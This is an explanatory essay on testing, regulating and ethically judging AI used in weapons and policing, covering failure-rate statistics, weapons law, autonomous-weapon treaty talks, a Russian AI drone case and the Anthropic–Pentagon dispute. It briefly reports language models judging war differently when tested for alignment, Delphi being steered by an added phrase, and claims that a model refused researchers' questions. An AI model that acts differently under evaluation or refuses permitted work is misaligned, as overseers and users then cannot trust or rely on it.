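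*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models through simulated nuclear crises and reports that they reasoned in sophisticated ways. In one scenario, the briefing states that the opponent intends to overthrow the model's government, that defeat would end the nation's independence, and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be following the briefing, regardless of its own preferences. A maker still has reason to worry, because officials in a real crisis might write a very similar briefing.

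### Hidden values or changing answers

One reading of this research is that models have fairly stable values that don't show in ordinary conversation. The coherence of the choices supports this, as does Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a simple program could predict larger models' utilities from their internal activity almost as well as from their choices. That finding suggests that the models contain information about their utilities, but not that this information guides what they do. The other reading is that models' answers depend on the task and the type of question, with no fixed values behind them. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this reading, and the inconsistent prices that Ford and colleagues recorded also fit it.

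Models reliably rank saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt, across different tasks. But a threat-assessment system is needed for closer comparisons, such as between the residents of two towns, and those are the most likely to change with the context.

If the values are stable, a maker who tested the model only by asking whether it treats nationalities equally may have been falsely reassured. The bias would then push every customer's results in the same direction, and more data from the same model would not average it out. Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining models to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. In their experiment, this reduced political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. Retraining would be a promising remedy for stable values, but a maker would still need to know whether it works when the task changes.

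If the answers depend on context, even an honest and careful test describes only the context in which the maker ran it. Suppose a planning tool must choose between two strikes that would achieve the same military result, one killing three civilians in one country and the other killing five in another. The tool will recommend the deadlier strike if it gives a life in the first country more than about 1.67 times the weight of a life in the second. In the maker's test the ratio is 1.2, so the tool recommends the strike that kills three. If the customer's report template doubles the ratio to 2.4, the tool recommends the strike that kills five.

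Testing a language model can change its answers, according to the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). If that is true of the model a maker has chosen, more questions of the same kind will only show her more about how it behaves during tests.

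## What testing and review can show before release

A maker who tests a system before release can estimate an upper limit on how often it will fail. More trials can support a lower limit, but the limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. If the tests leave too much uncertain, she can restrict what the system does, so that less depends on her predictions. Governments also require some developers to submit their evidence for review, but the rules for weapons and for police software differ widely, and some systems are covered by neither.

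### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

A maker wants to claim that her system wrongly flags fewer than one harmless object in 10,000. She tests it on n harmless objects, and it flags none of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out therefore satisfies:

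(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

n ≈ 3 / p

Under the rule of three, a maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95 percent confidence that her system's failure rate is below one in 10,000. She can defeat the test by repeating it until she gets a clean run. If the true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 and she repeats the full test 14 times, she has about an even chance of at least one clean run.

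A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 47,000. A system must also fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate must be about one in 285,000.

Trials with real aircraft or vehicles are expensive. In 2003, Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000 friendly flights. The US Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake to rule out that rate beforehand, more than the coalition flew in the whole war. Much smaller tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, because one failure is enough to reveal a kind of error. A maker with a small budget will therefore usually learn more by looking for failures than by trying to certify that they are rare.

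A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but it tests the system only on what its programmers thought to include. Trials also have to be independent, and 30,000 video frames of the same car park on the same afternoon count as very few independent trials. To make the claim separately for daylight, dusk, rain and snow, the maker needs about 30,000 clean trials in each.

### When the result stops applying

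Distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and real ones, can invalidate a good test result even if it affects only a small share of cases. Suppose all 30,000 trials took place in daylight, but one object in ten appears at dusk, when the system fails once in 100 times. The dusk cases alone produce an overall failure rate of one in 1,000, ten times the rate the maker claimed. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed this way in 1991, because soldiers ran its computer longer than the specialists had expected.

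An enemy makes matters worse by looking for conditions in which the system fails. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which American engineers spent days training a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. More trials with walking Marines would not have revealed the weakness. An enemy who finds such a trick can repeat it, so a failure that would occur once in 10,000 times by chance may occur every time. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

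Some systems keep learning after release, so the version in use is no longer the one the maker tested. A gun detector might learn from the alerts that school staff dismiss. If tired staff dismiss blurred images without looking closely, the detector will gradually learn to ignore guns in blurred images. A maker who updated the detector every week and wanted the same assurance for each version would need about 1.6 million clean trials a year.

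Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* makes this argument about weapons and adds that an enemy could feed a learning system misleading data. Its examples are drone attacks in Ukraine, which it acknowledges do not involve weapons that learned on the battlefield. Police forecasting software, with its feedback loops, is a more familiar case. A maker can avoid the problem by freezing the software between tests, but the frozen software cannot adapt when an enemy invents a new decoy.

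### Limits in place of prediction

A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from errors even if nobody knows the failure rate. A drone that has to wait for fresh orders after two strikes can hit at most two wrong targets before someone looks at the results. Without a cap, it could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of ammunition. But the same cap would be disastrous for a ship facing 50 incoming missiles, because its defenses would have to wait for orders after engaging the first two.

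Limiting where and for how long the system operates reduces the number of harmless people and objects it encounters. If three civilian vehicles an hour drive through an area, a weapon active there for 20 minutes will encounter one on average, and one active for ten hours will encounter 30. A shorter period also leaves less time for circumstances to change. In an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon. The law then protects him, but the weapon may not detect the change.

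These limits also have drawbacks. An enemy who learns the boundaries can stay outside them, and whoever draws them needs current information. For example, a boundary around the old military compound at Minab would have included the school.

Restricting the type of target helps most when the target has a distinctive signature. Gisel considers the risks of a warship's missile defences relatively limited because they operate on the high seas against missiles that sensors can identify. He is more worried about loitering munitions, which search for an enemy radar and dive onto it, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. Restricting a weapon to radars would make it possible to foresee what type of object it will strike, but not who will be nearby. The restricted weapon would also be useless against an enemy in ordinary pickup trucks.

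A system can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence is low. Say a checkpoint detector has high confidence about 900 of 1,000 vehicles and gets nine of those wrong, but would get 30 of the other 100 wrong. Passing those 100 to a person reduces the detector's own errors from 39 to nine. The maker can also tell the customer to employ enough staff for about 100 inspections per 1,000 vehicles. But a system can have high confidence in a wrong answer about something unlike its training data, and then it will not abstain. Abstaining is also little use if nobody can take over. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams communications, and a weapon there may be unable to pass a case to its operator.

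In a staged release, the maker first runs the system silently, scoring real footage without sending alerts. This shows, without harming anyone, how many false alarms it would raise. A silent run would not have revealed that Kenwood's principal could miss a cancellation on her phone, because there would have been no alert to cancel. The maker then sends live alerts at a few sites. If ten schools use a detector for 180 days without a needless armed response, the maker has 1,800 school-days of evidence. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 600 school-days, or 30 needless armed responses a year in a district of 100 schools. A small pilot is good for finding design faults but gives little evidence about rare harms. Its risks also fall on the students at the first schools, and if the detector works, the other schools go without it in the meantime.

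Incident reporting can reveal the error rate after release, provided the maker also knows how often customers use the system. If customers report only one error in five, the measured rate will be a fifth of the true rate. They have reasons not to report errors, including embarrassment and lawsuits. Some customers don't keep the records. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Even with good reporting, someone has usually suffered the harm before the maker learns of it.

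### What weapons reviewers ask for

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, a member state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends on how reliably it distinguishes targets from everything else in the places where the state expects to use it. Reviewers therefore need the maker's test results and an honest description of the test conditions.

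The legal duty falls on the state, so a company has to supply evidence only if its customer demands it. The treaty sets no testing method or acceptable failure rate, and states do not have to publish their reviews. It covers weapons and methods of warfare, so it does not apply to a police risk list. Lawyers can argue about whether it covers software like Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not strike them. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policies.

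The current version of one of those policies, Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon manually.

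Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. If the maker later changes the algorithms substantially, or the military wants to use the weapon in a very different environment, the process starts again. The Congressional Research Service says that changes caused by machine learning also require new tests. A maker working under the directive must therefore take distribution shift, enemy deception and learning after release seriously. But the directive requires "sufficient confidence" and leaves officials to set minimum levels of reliability, so she cannot work out how many trials she needs until they do.

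The directive exempts some supervised weapons from the senior approvals, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as Patriot and Aegis do. The rationale is that these weapons are meant for use against objects and a person can intervene, but Patriot also met both conditions in 2003, when it killed three airmen. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, though the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

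The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. A larger change may be coming. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS wants the update to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, even if it is not part of any weapon. That would close a gap, because the present directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

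Other recent changes give speed more weight. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons and sensors. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials should complete legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. They must also use test results from elsewhere in the government when commanders face the same threat, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.

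Hegseth is right that delay is also a risk, since a drone can kill soldiers while their commander waits for a signature. Time-limited approvals could also allow staged release. The danger is misjudging what counts as a material change. A detector that works at a desert base may fail beside a civilian airport, even against the same type of drone. The Pentagon is also short of people to assess such changes. According to KJZZ, the office that helps teach staff its guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February.

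### Europe's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The European Union's AI Act, unlike Article 36, applies directly to companies. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, such as address, age or associates. The ban covers both selling such a system for this purpose and using it. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover tools that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

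The ban's effect depends largely on the word "solely". A police force could not use a risk score based only on where people live and whom they know. A score also based on verified conduct may instead fall into the Act's high-risk category. Once the duties for that category take effect, makers will have to manage known risks, document accuracy and design for human oversight. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because they do not assess individuals.

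The ban also concerns the inputs to a score, whereas the problem with Adam's and Ben's scores was what the model was trained to predict. A model could use only verified facts about each man and still rank Ben as more dangerous, because police in his district make more arrests.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security and the laws of war already govern armed conflict. Under the Act, a European company could therefore sell an intelligence agency a score that it could not sell to the police. A programme like SKYNET would fall outside the Act, even though people it wrongly flagged could face much worse than a police visit.

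The US Department of Homeland Security has a narrower rule that bars its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests or searches. The department revised its AI policy in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including prohibitions, where the law and government-wide policy allow. A maker who relies on the rule to prevent arrests based solely on her software cannot be sure it will stay in force.

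### The argument over banning some weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two types of autonomous weapon, including those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricts the rest. It has grown more worried about such unpredictability in 2026 because it sees AI systems showing the potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, according to a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

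The second type is weapons designed or used to target people directly. Gisel says that such weapons reduce people to data, so that a machine process decides who lives and dies. A practical objection is that they are hard to test. To claim that a weapon fails to recognise fewer than one surrender in 10,000, a maker would have to test it on about 30,000 realistic surrenders without a failure, including surrenders by wounded, frightened and badly equipped people. Actors could stage some of them, but it is hard to see how anyone could run enough tests to support the claim.

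The main reply to calls for a ban is that existing law is sufficient. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They forbid indiscriminate attacks and require precautions, and Article 36 requires a review. On this view, a weapon too unpredictable to use lawfully is already illegal, and a broad ban could outlaw weapons that would spare civilians. The United States, which opposes a ban, argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians.

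This reply is fairly strong for unpredictable weapons, since the ICRC itself thinks that some of them would probably be unlawful by nature. With a treaty, though, makers would know in advance what they may not build, instead of depending on each state's own review. The reply is much weaker for weapons that target people. Existing law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants and does not clearly forbid them to let a machine select the targets, so banning these weapons would change the law. Supporters of such weapons can argue that soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering, and that a machine with a lower error rate would save lives. That argument needs reliable error rates for both, which nobody has. Even good rates would not answer Gisel's moral objection, which does not depend on how often the machine is right.

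States argued over these positions for five days in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and ABC Color also names Israel among the countries that blocked them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text calls on states to "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

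Over the next two years, a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They have already agreed on some possible elements. The result is weaker than most members wanted but stronger than that of the previous review conference, in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations at that conference, and that it agreed only to ten days of further talks.

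The new mandate does not restrict any weapon in the meantime, so a maker who starts a design now may finish it before she knows which rules will apply. Supporters of a ban could also leave the convention's consensus process and write a separate treaty, as states did for antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. They could then agree on strict rules much sooner, but the rules would bind only the countries that joined. The United States and Russia have stayed out of both earlier treaties.

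## Whether to build it, given the uses others may find

Until states agree on rules for autonomous weapons, makers have to decide largely for themselves whether to build them. Makers of unarmed systems face a similar decision, because a customer can use a score for a purpose it wasn't meant for. Even a maker who tests the intended use cannot test every other use that people will find.

### The claim that machines could fight more lawfully

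The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for building autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that machines could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers, though he does not expect them to be perfect. Part of his evidence is a survey by US Army medical staff in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

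Soldiers sometimes commit such acts out of fear, anger or a wish to avenge dead friends, none of which a robot would feel. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has better evidence, even if waiting means losing the robot. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to the attack they expect. He cites the USS Vincennes, and the ship's data tapes support him.

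The Patriot shootdowns weaken the argument, because the computer itself misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. A lower error rate per attack is also not enough if the machine makes attacks cheaper and therefore more common. Suppose soldiers wrongly strike civilians in two attacks out of 100, and a machine does so in one out of 100. If commanders with the machine order 300 attacks instead of 100, wrongful strikes will rise from two to three. In 2013, Arkin himself supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could meet international standards.

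### How the ethical governor refuses to fire

Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. He named it after the device that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described one version in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009).

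The weapon starts without permission to fire. When the robot proposes a strike, the governor turns what the robot has perceived into statements, such as "the target is an enemy tank" or "the target is in a cemetery". It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a single match is enough for a veto. It then checks a list of obligations, which are orders to attack certain kinds of target, and at least one of them must apply. A strike that merely breaks no rule is therefore still not allowed. Finally, the governor looks for a combination of weapon, aim and firing position that would achieve the military purpose without unacceptable harm to civilians. In short:

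permission to fire = no prohibition applies AND an obligation applies AND the expected civilian harm is acceptable

In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor held its fire.

The governor is weak because it relies on information that may be false. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 would hit civilians, and its classifier recognises 80 of those 100. A governor with flawless rules will veto the 80 and permit the other 20, because the classifier has labelled those targets as combatants. More rules about civilians would not stop any of those 20 strikes. At Minab, the governor would have received a database entry that listed the site as a military facility.

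The governor can require more certainty before it permits a strike, but this helps only if the classifier's confidence is calibrated. Some rules also require a judgement that sensor data can't settle, such as how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage. The governor would enforce whatever limit it was given, even a lax one.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen divide approaches to building ethical machines into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down system applies principles its designers wrote, while a bottom-up system learns from examples or experience. The governor is mainly top-down, so a reviewer can read its rules and work out what it will do with a given description of a target, but it has no rule for a situation its designers did not think of.

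Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is an example of the bottom-up approach. Its makers trained a language model on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. Delphi could judge cases that nobody had written a rule for, but users found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve of an atrocity it had condemned. The maker of a learned governor, like the maker of any learned system, could not list in advance what it would permit.

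Wallach and Allen favour combining written rules with learning. A modern weapon with a governor would probably combine them anyway, with a learned classifier supplying descriptions and written rules determining the response to each. The maker could then foresee the response to any given description, but not always how the classifier would describe a particular person.

### Forge's case against designing weapons

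A buyer can remove a governor, and a rival can copy the weapon without it. John Forge, a philosopher of science, thinks this uncertainty about later uses makes all weapons design wrong. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he debates this with Jai Galliott, who has worked on the ethics of military robots for armed forces.

Forge starts from the principle that harming someone, or providing the means to do so, is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm. Making weapons for defence or deterrence can meet this test, and he thinks Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany. Designing a weapon is different, in his view, because others can reproduce the design in other times and places. T-34s later helped suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. A designer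 cannot know or guess all such uses, so Forge concludes that she can never have good reason to think they will all be justified.

Forge's conclusion relies on a stricter test than the one he began with. A design that saved 1,000 people and wrongly killed 100 would prevent more harm than it caused, even though some of its uses were unjustified. He could reply that a designer cannot estimate those totals either. That reply is convincing for a rifle that dozens of armies may use for 70 years, but less so for missile-defence software that runs on one navy's ships and stops working without regular updates.

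Galliott agrees that designers bear some responsibility for foreseeable misuse and for malfunctions. But he thinks that people with the skill to reduce harm have a duty to use it, and that withdrawing may leave the work to "a less reputable manufacturer". He suggests weapons that recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike, or that store the locations of schools and hospitals. Forge answers that, on his view of morality, people are not to blame for failing to prevent harm, so a designer can decline the work without blame.

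Few people would accept such a sharp distinction between causing harm and allowing it, especially when they could easily prevent the harm. But Galliott also goes too far when he says it could be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has approved. Public support for a weapon doesn't make its uses just, and he doesn't explain why it should override the designer's judgement. His safeguards also depend on good information, since a weapon programmed to avoid schools can avoid only those on its map.

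Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would also condemn car designers, since cars kill people. Forge replies that a car's primary purpose, the one its designer intends, is transport. Driving a lorry into a crowd is a secondary use, and the lorry's designer is not responsible for it. Under this distinction, Forge's ban covers a classifier built to pick targets for a gun but not a school camera system that sends alerts. The distinction is less helpful for a risk score that police commissioned to prevent shootings and an army later uses to choose targets. Killing was not the score's primary purpose, but its maker may have foreseen the army's interest. In such cases, what the maker could foresee matters more than what she designed the score to do.

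### Death as a member of a category

Some people would object to a weapon that selects human targets even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. A soldier can consider whether this particular person has to die, and may decide to spare him. A classifier compares measurements with a profile, so it selects the victim only as a member of a category. Heyns and others think this violates human dignity.

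The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that autonomous weapons threaten dignity no more than other weapons with the same effects. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates does not consider its victims one by one either, and a human order does not make death by shrapnel dignified. Supporters of the objection can answer that someone at least considered whether to attack that place at that time. But then the objection also applies to some systems in which a human approves each target. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets did not have time to consider whether each man should die.

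The objection is hardest to defend if the machine would save lives. If a machine would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill twenty, refusing to use it means ten more deaths, and how the other ten die seems a weak reason to accept that. The objection is much stronger while nobody has shown that the machine would do better. It is also easy for a maker to apply, because she doesn't have to predict errors. She knows when she writes the target profile whether it describes missiles or people.

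### How a rescue tool can become a weapon

A system's use can change gradually, without anyone deciding to turn it into a weapon. Suppose a company makes software that finds people in drone footage for mountain rescue teams. A second company reuses the person-finding component in a border surveillance product. An army buys that product and lowers the detection threshold because its analysts complain about missed crossings. Later, a contractor connects the alerts to an armed drone. The original engineers wrote no weapons code, and most of their software may be unchanged.

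Each change makes the original test results less useful. The rescue company tested its component on lost hikers in bright jackets, so its error rate may not hold for people hiding in a wood. A false alarm also does more harm with a new customer. A rescue team that walks to a rock loses an hour, whereas a border patrol may arrest someone. Lowering the threshold means that a larger share of the people the software flags are harmless. In the earlier example with a million people, lowering it from 50 percent to 1 percent cut the share of flagged people who were threats from 60 percent to about 6 percent. That may be tolerable when an analyst looks at each picture, but once the score controls a weapon, there may be nobody to rule out the 94 percent who are harmless.

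In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues measured how often academic work is used for surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and found that 90 percent of these papers and 86 percent of these patents extracted data about people. Five times as many papers were linked to surveillance-enabling patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Many documents called people "objects" instead of mentioning them directly.

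The links between the research and surveillance in these figures are common enough that a researcher who publishes a better method for tracking pedestrians can foresee its use in surveillance. The figures do not show how much surveillance the research caused, because many patents never lead to a product, software that extracts data about people may help a car avoid them, and the field grew greatly between the two decades.

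In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus examined how engineers think about the uses others may find for their work. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the questions in ethics guidelines. The engineers often felt these questions were outside their power or responsibility, and many expected someone earlier or later in the supply chain to deal with them. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity saves a great deal of labour, but it also allows people to make a part while knowing very little about the finished product.

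Although a study of 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, it identifies a gap that makers can look for in their own work. In the rescue software example, the first company may assume that the border company will test the component again. The border company may assume that the first company's tests were enough, though either could call the other to check.

### What the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia shows

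The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have carried a part with an equally ordinary origin. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes the *New York Times* investigation more fully. The drone's software had reportedly targeted propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded before reaching them, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

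If this account is right, the software may have recognised exactly what its makers wanted it to. The three people died because the drone steered badly and because someone had sent it to attack a place where civilians buy fuel. A more accurate classifier would not have removed that danger.

No public record shows what the drone's software decided in its last seconds, so the claim that it chose the target is an inference. Investigators noticed that Russian drones in the area lacked antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that this alone would not prove that a drone picked its own target, since it could have followed a programmed route. An unencrypted computer module provides better evidence. Ukrainian specialists say it held images of the terrain and code showing which objects the system had learned to recognise and attack, including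 propane tanks. The module is good evidence of what such drones can do, but weaker evidence that this one chose its target.

Reports also differ on where investigators found the computers, a commercial Nvidia model called the Jetson Orin. The Insider says they came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Rzeczpospolita reports that *New York Times* journalists saw them in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Digital Trends says one was on board the drone that killed the three civilians, and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says that debris from this attack and others contained them. That drone therefore probably carried a Jetson Orin. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that, if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

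Nvidia confirmed that the device in the newspaper's photographs was its product. It sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and start-ups for a few hundred dollars, and says it does not sell it in Russia and cannot track every resale. That may be true, but the company can no longer treat this use as a surprise. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile in August, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West imposed broad export restrictions.

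Nvidia could ask more of its resellers, but it could not easily make a general-purpose computer that works in a delivery robot but not in a drone. The people who trained the software to find propane tanks had a much simpler choice, because they knew what they were building it to attack. Like Russia, Ukraine is developing such weapons. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that a former defence minister said these tests had killed no civilians.

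### Whether a maker can bind a buyer

A company that supplies a language model under contract seems to have more control over how its product is used than a company that sells computers through shops. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that control in 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Pentagon had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. For a time, Anthropic's Claude was the only model that Pentagon staff could use in classified settings. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

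Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough for them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

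The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. According to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its model had been used in the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried that troops could be at risk if the software refused a request in the next fight, and that a rogue developer might sabotage the model. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also argues on principle that a supplier of critical technology should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight.

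On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled one of them unlawful. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

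On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required bad intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The latter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations, unless a warning about a potential operation does not count as an objection.

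The ruling has critics. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

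On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, partly because they feared the designation would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

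Anthropic and the Pentagon both appeal to the limits of what a model's makers can foresee. Anthropic argues that a model its makers cannot fully rely on should not choose human targets on its own. The Pentagon argues that a model that might refuse an order endangers the troops who depend on it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable". The Pentagon's worry is a good reason to find another supplier, and Amodei accepted that it was free to do so. The courts disagree about whether that worry also justified the designation.

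Anthropic's limits did little to prevent the two uses beyond its own products. The Pentagon brought in OpenAI and xAI, and by September its technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon can take its business elsewhere. A maker can refuse to take part, but its terms restrict a buyer only while the buyer needs the maker more than it dislikes the terms.

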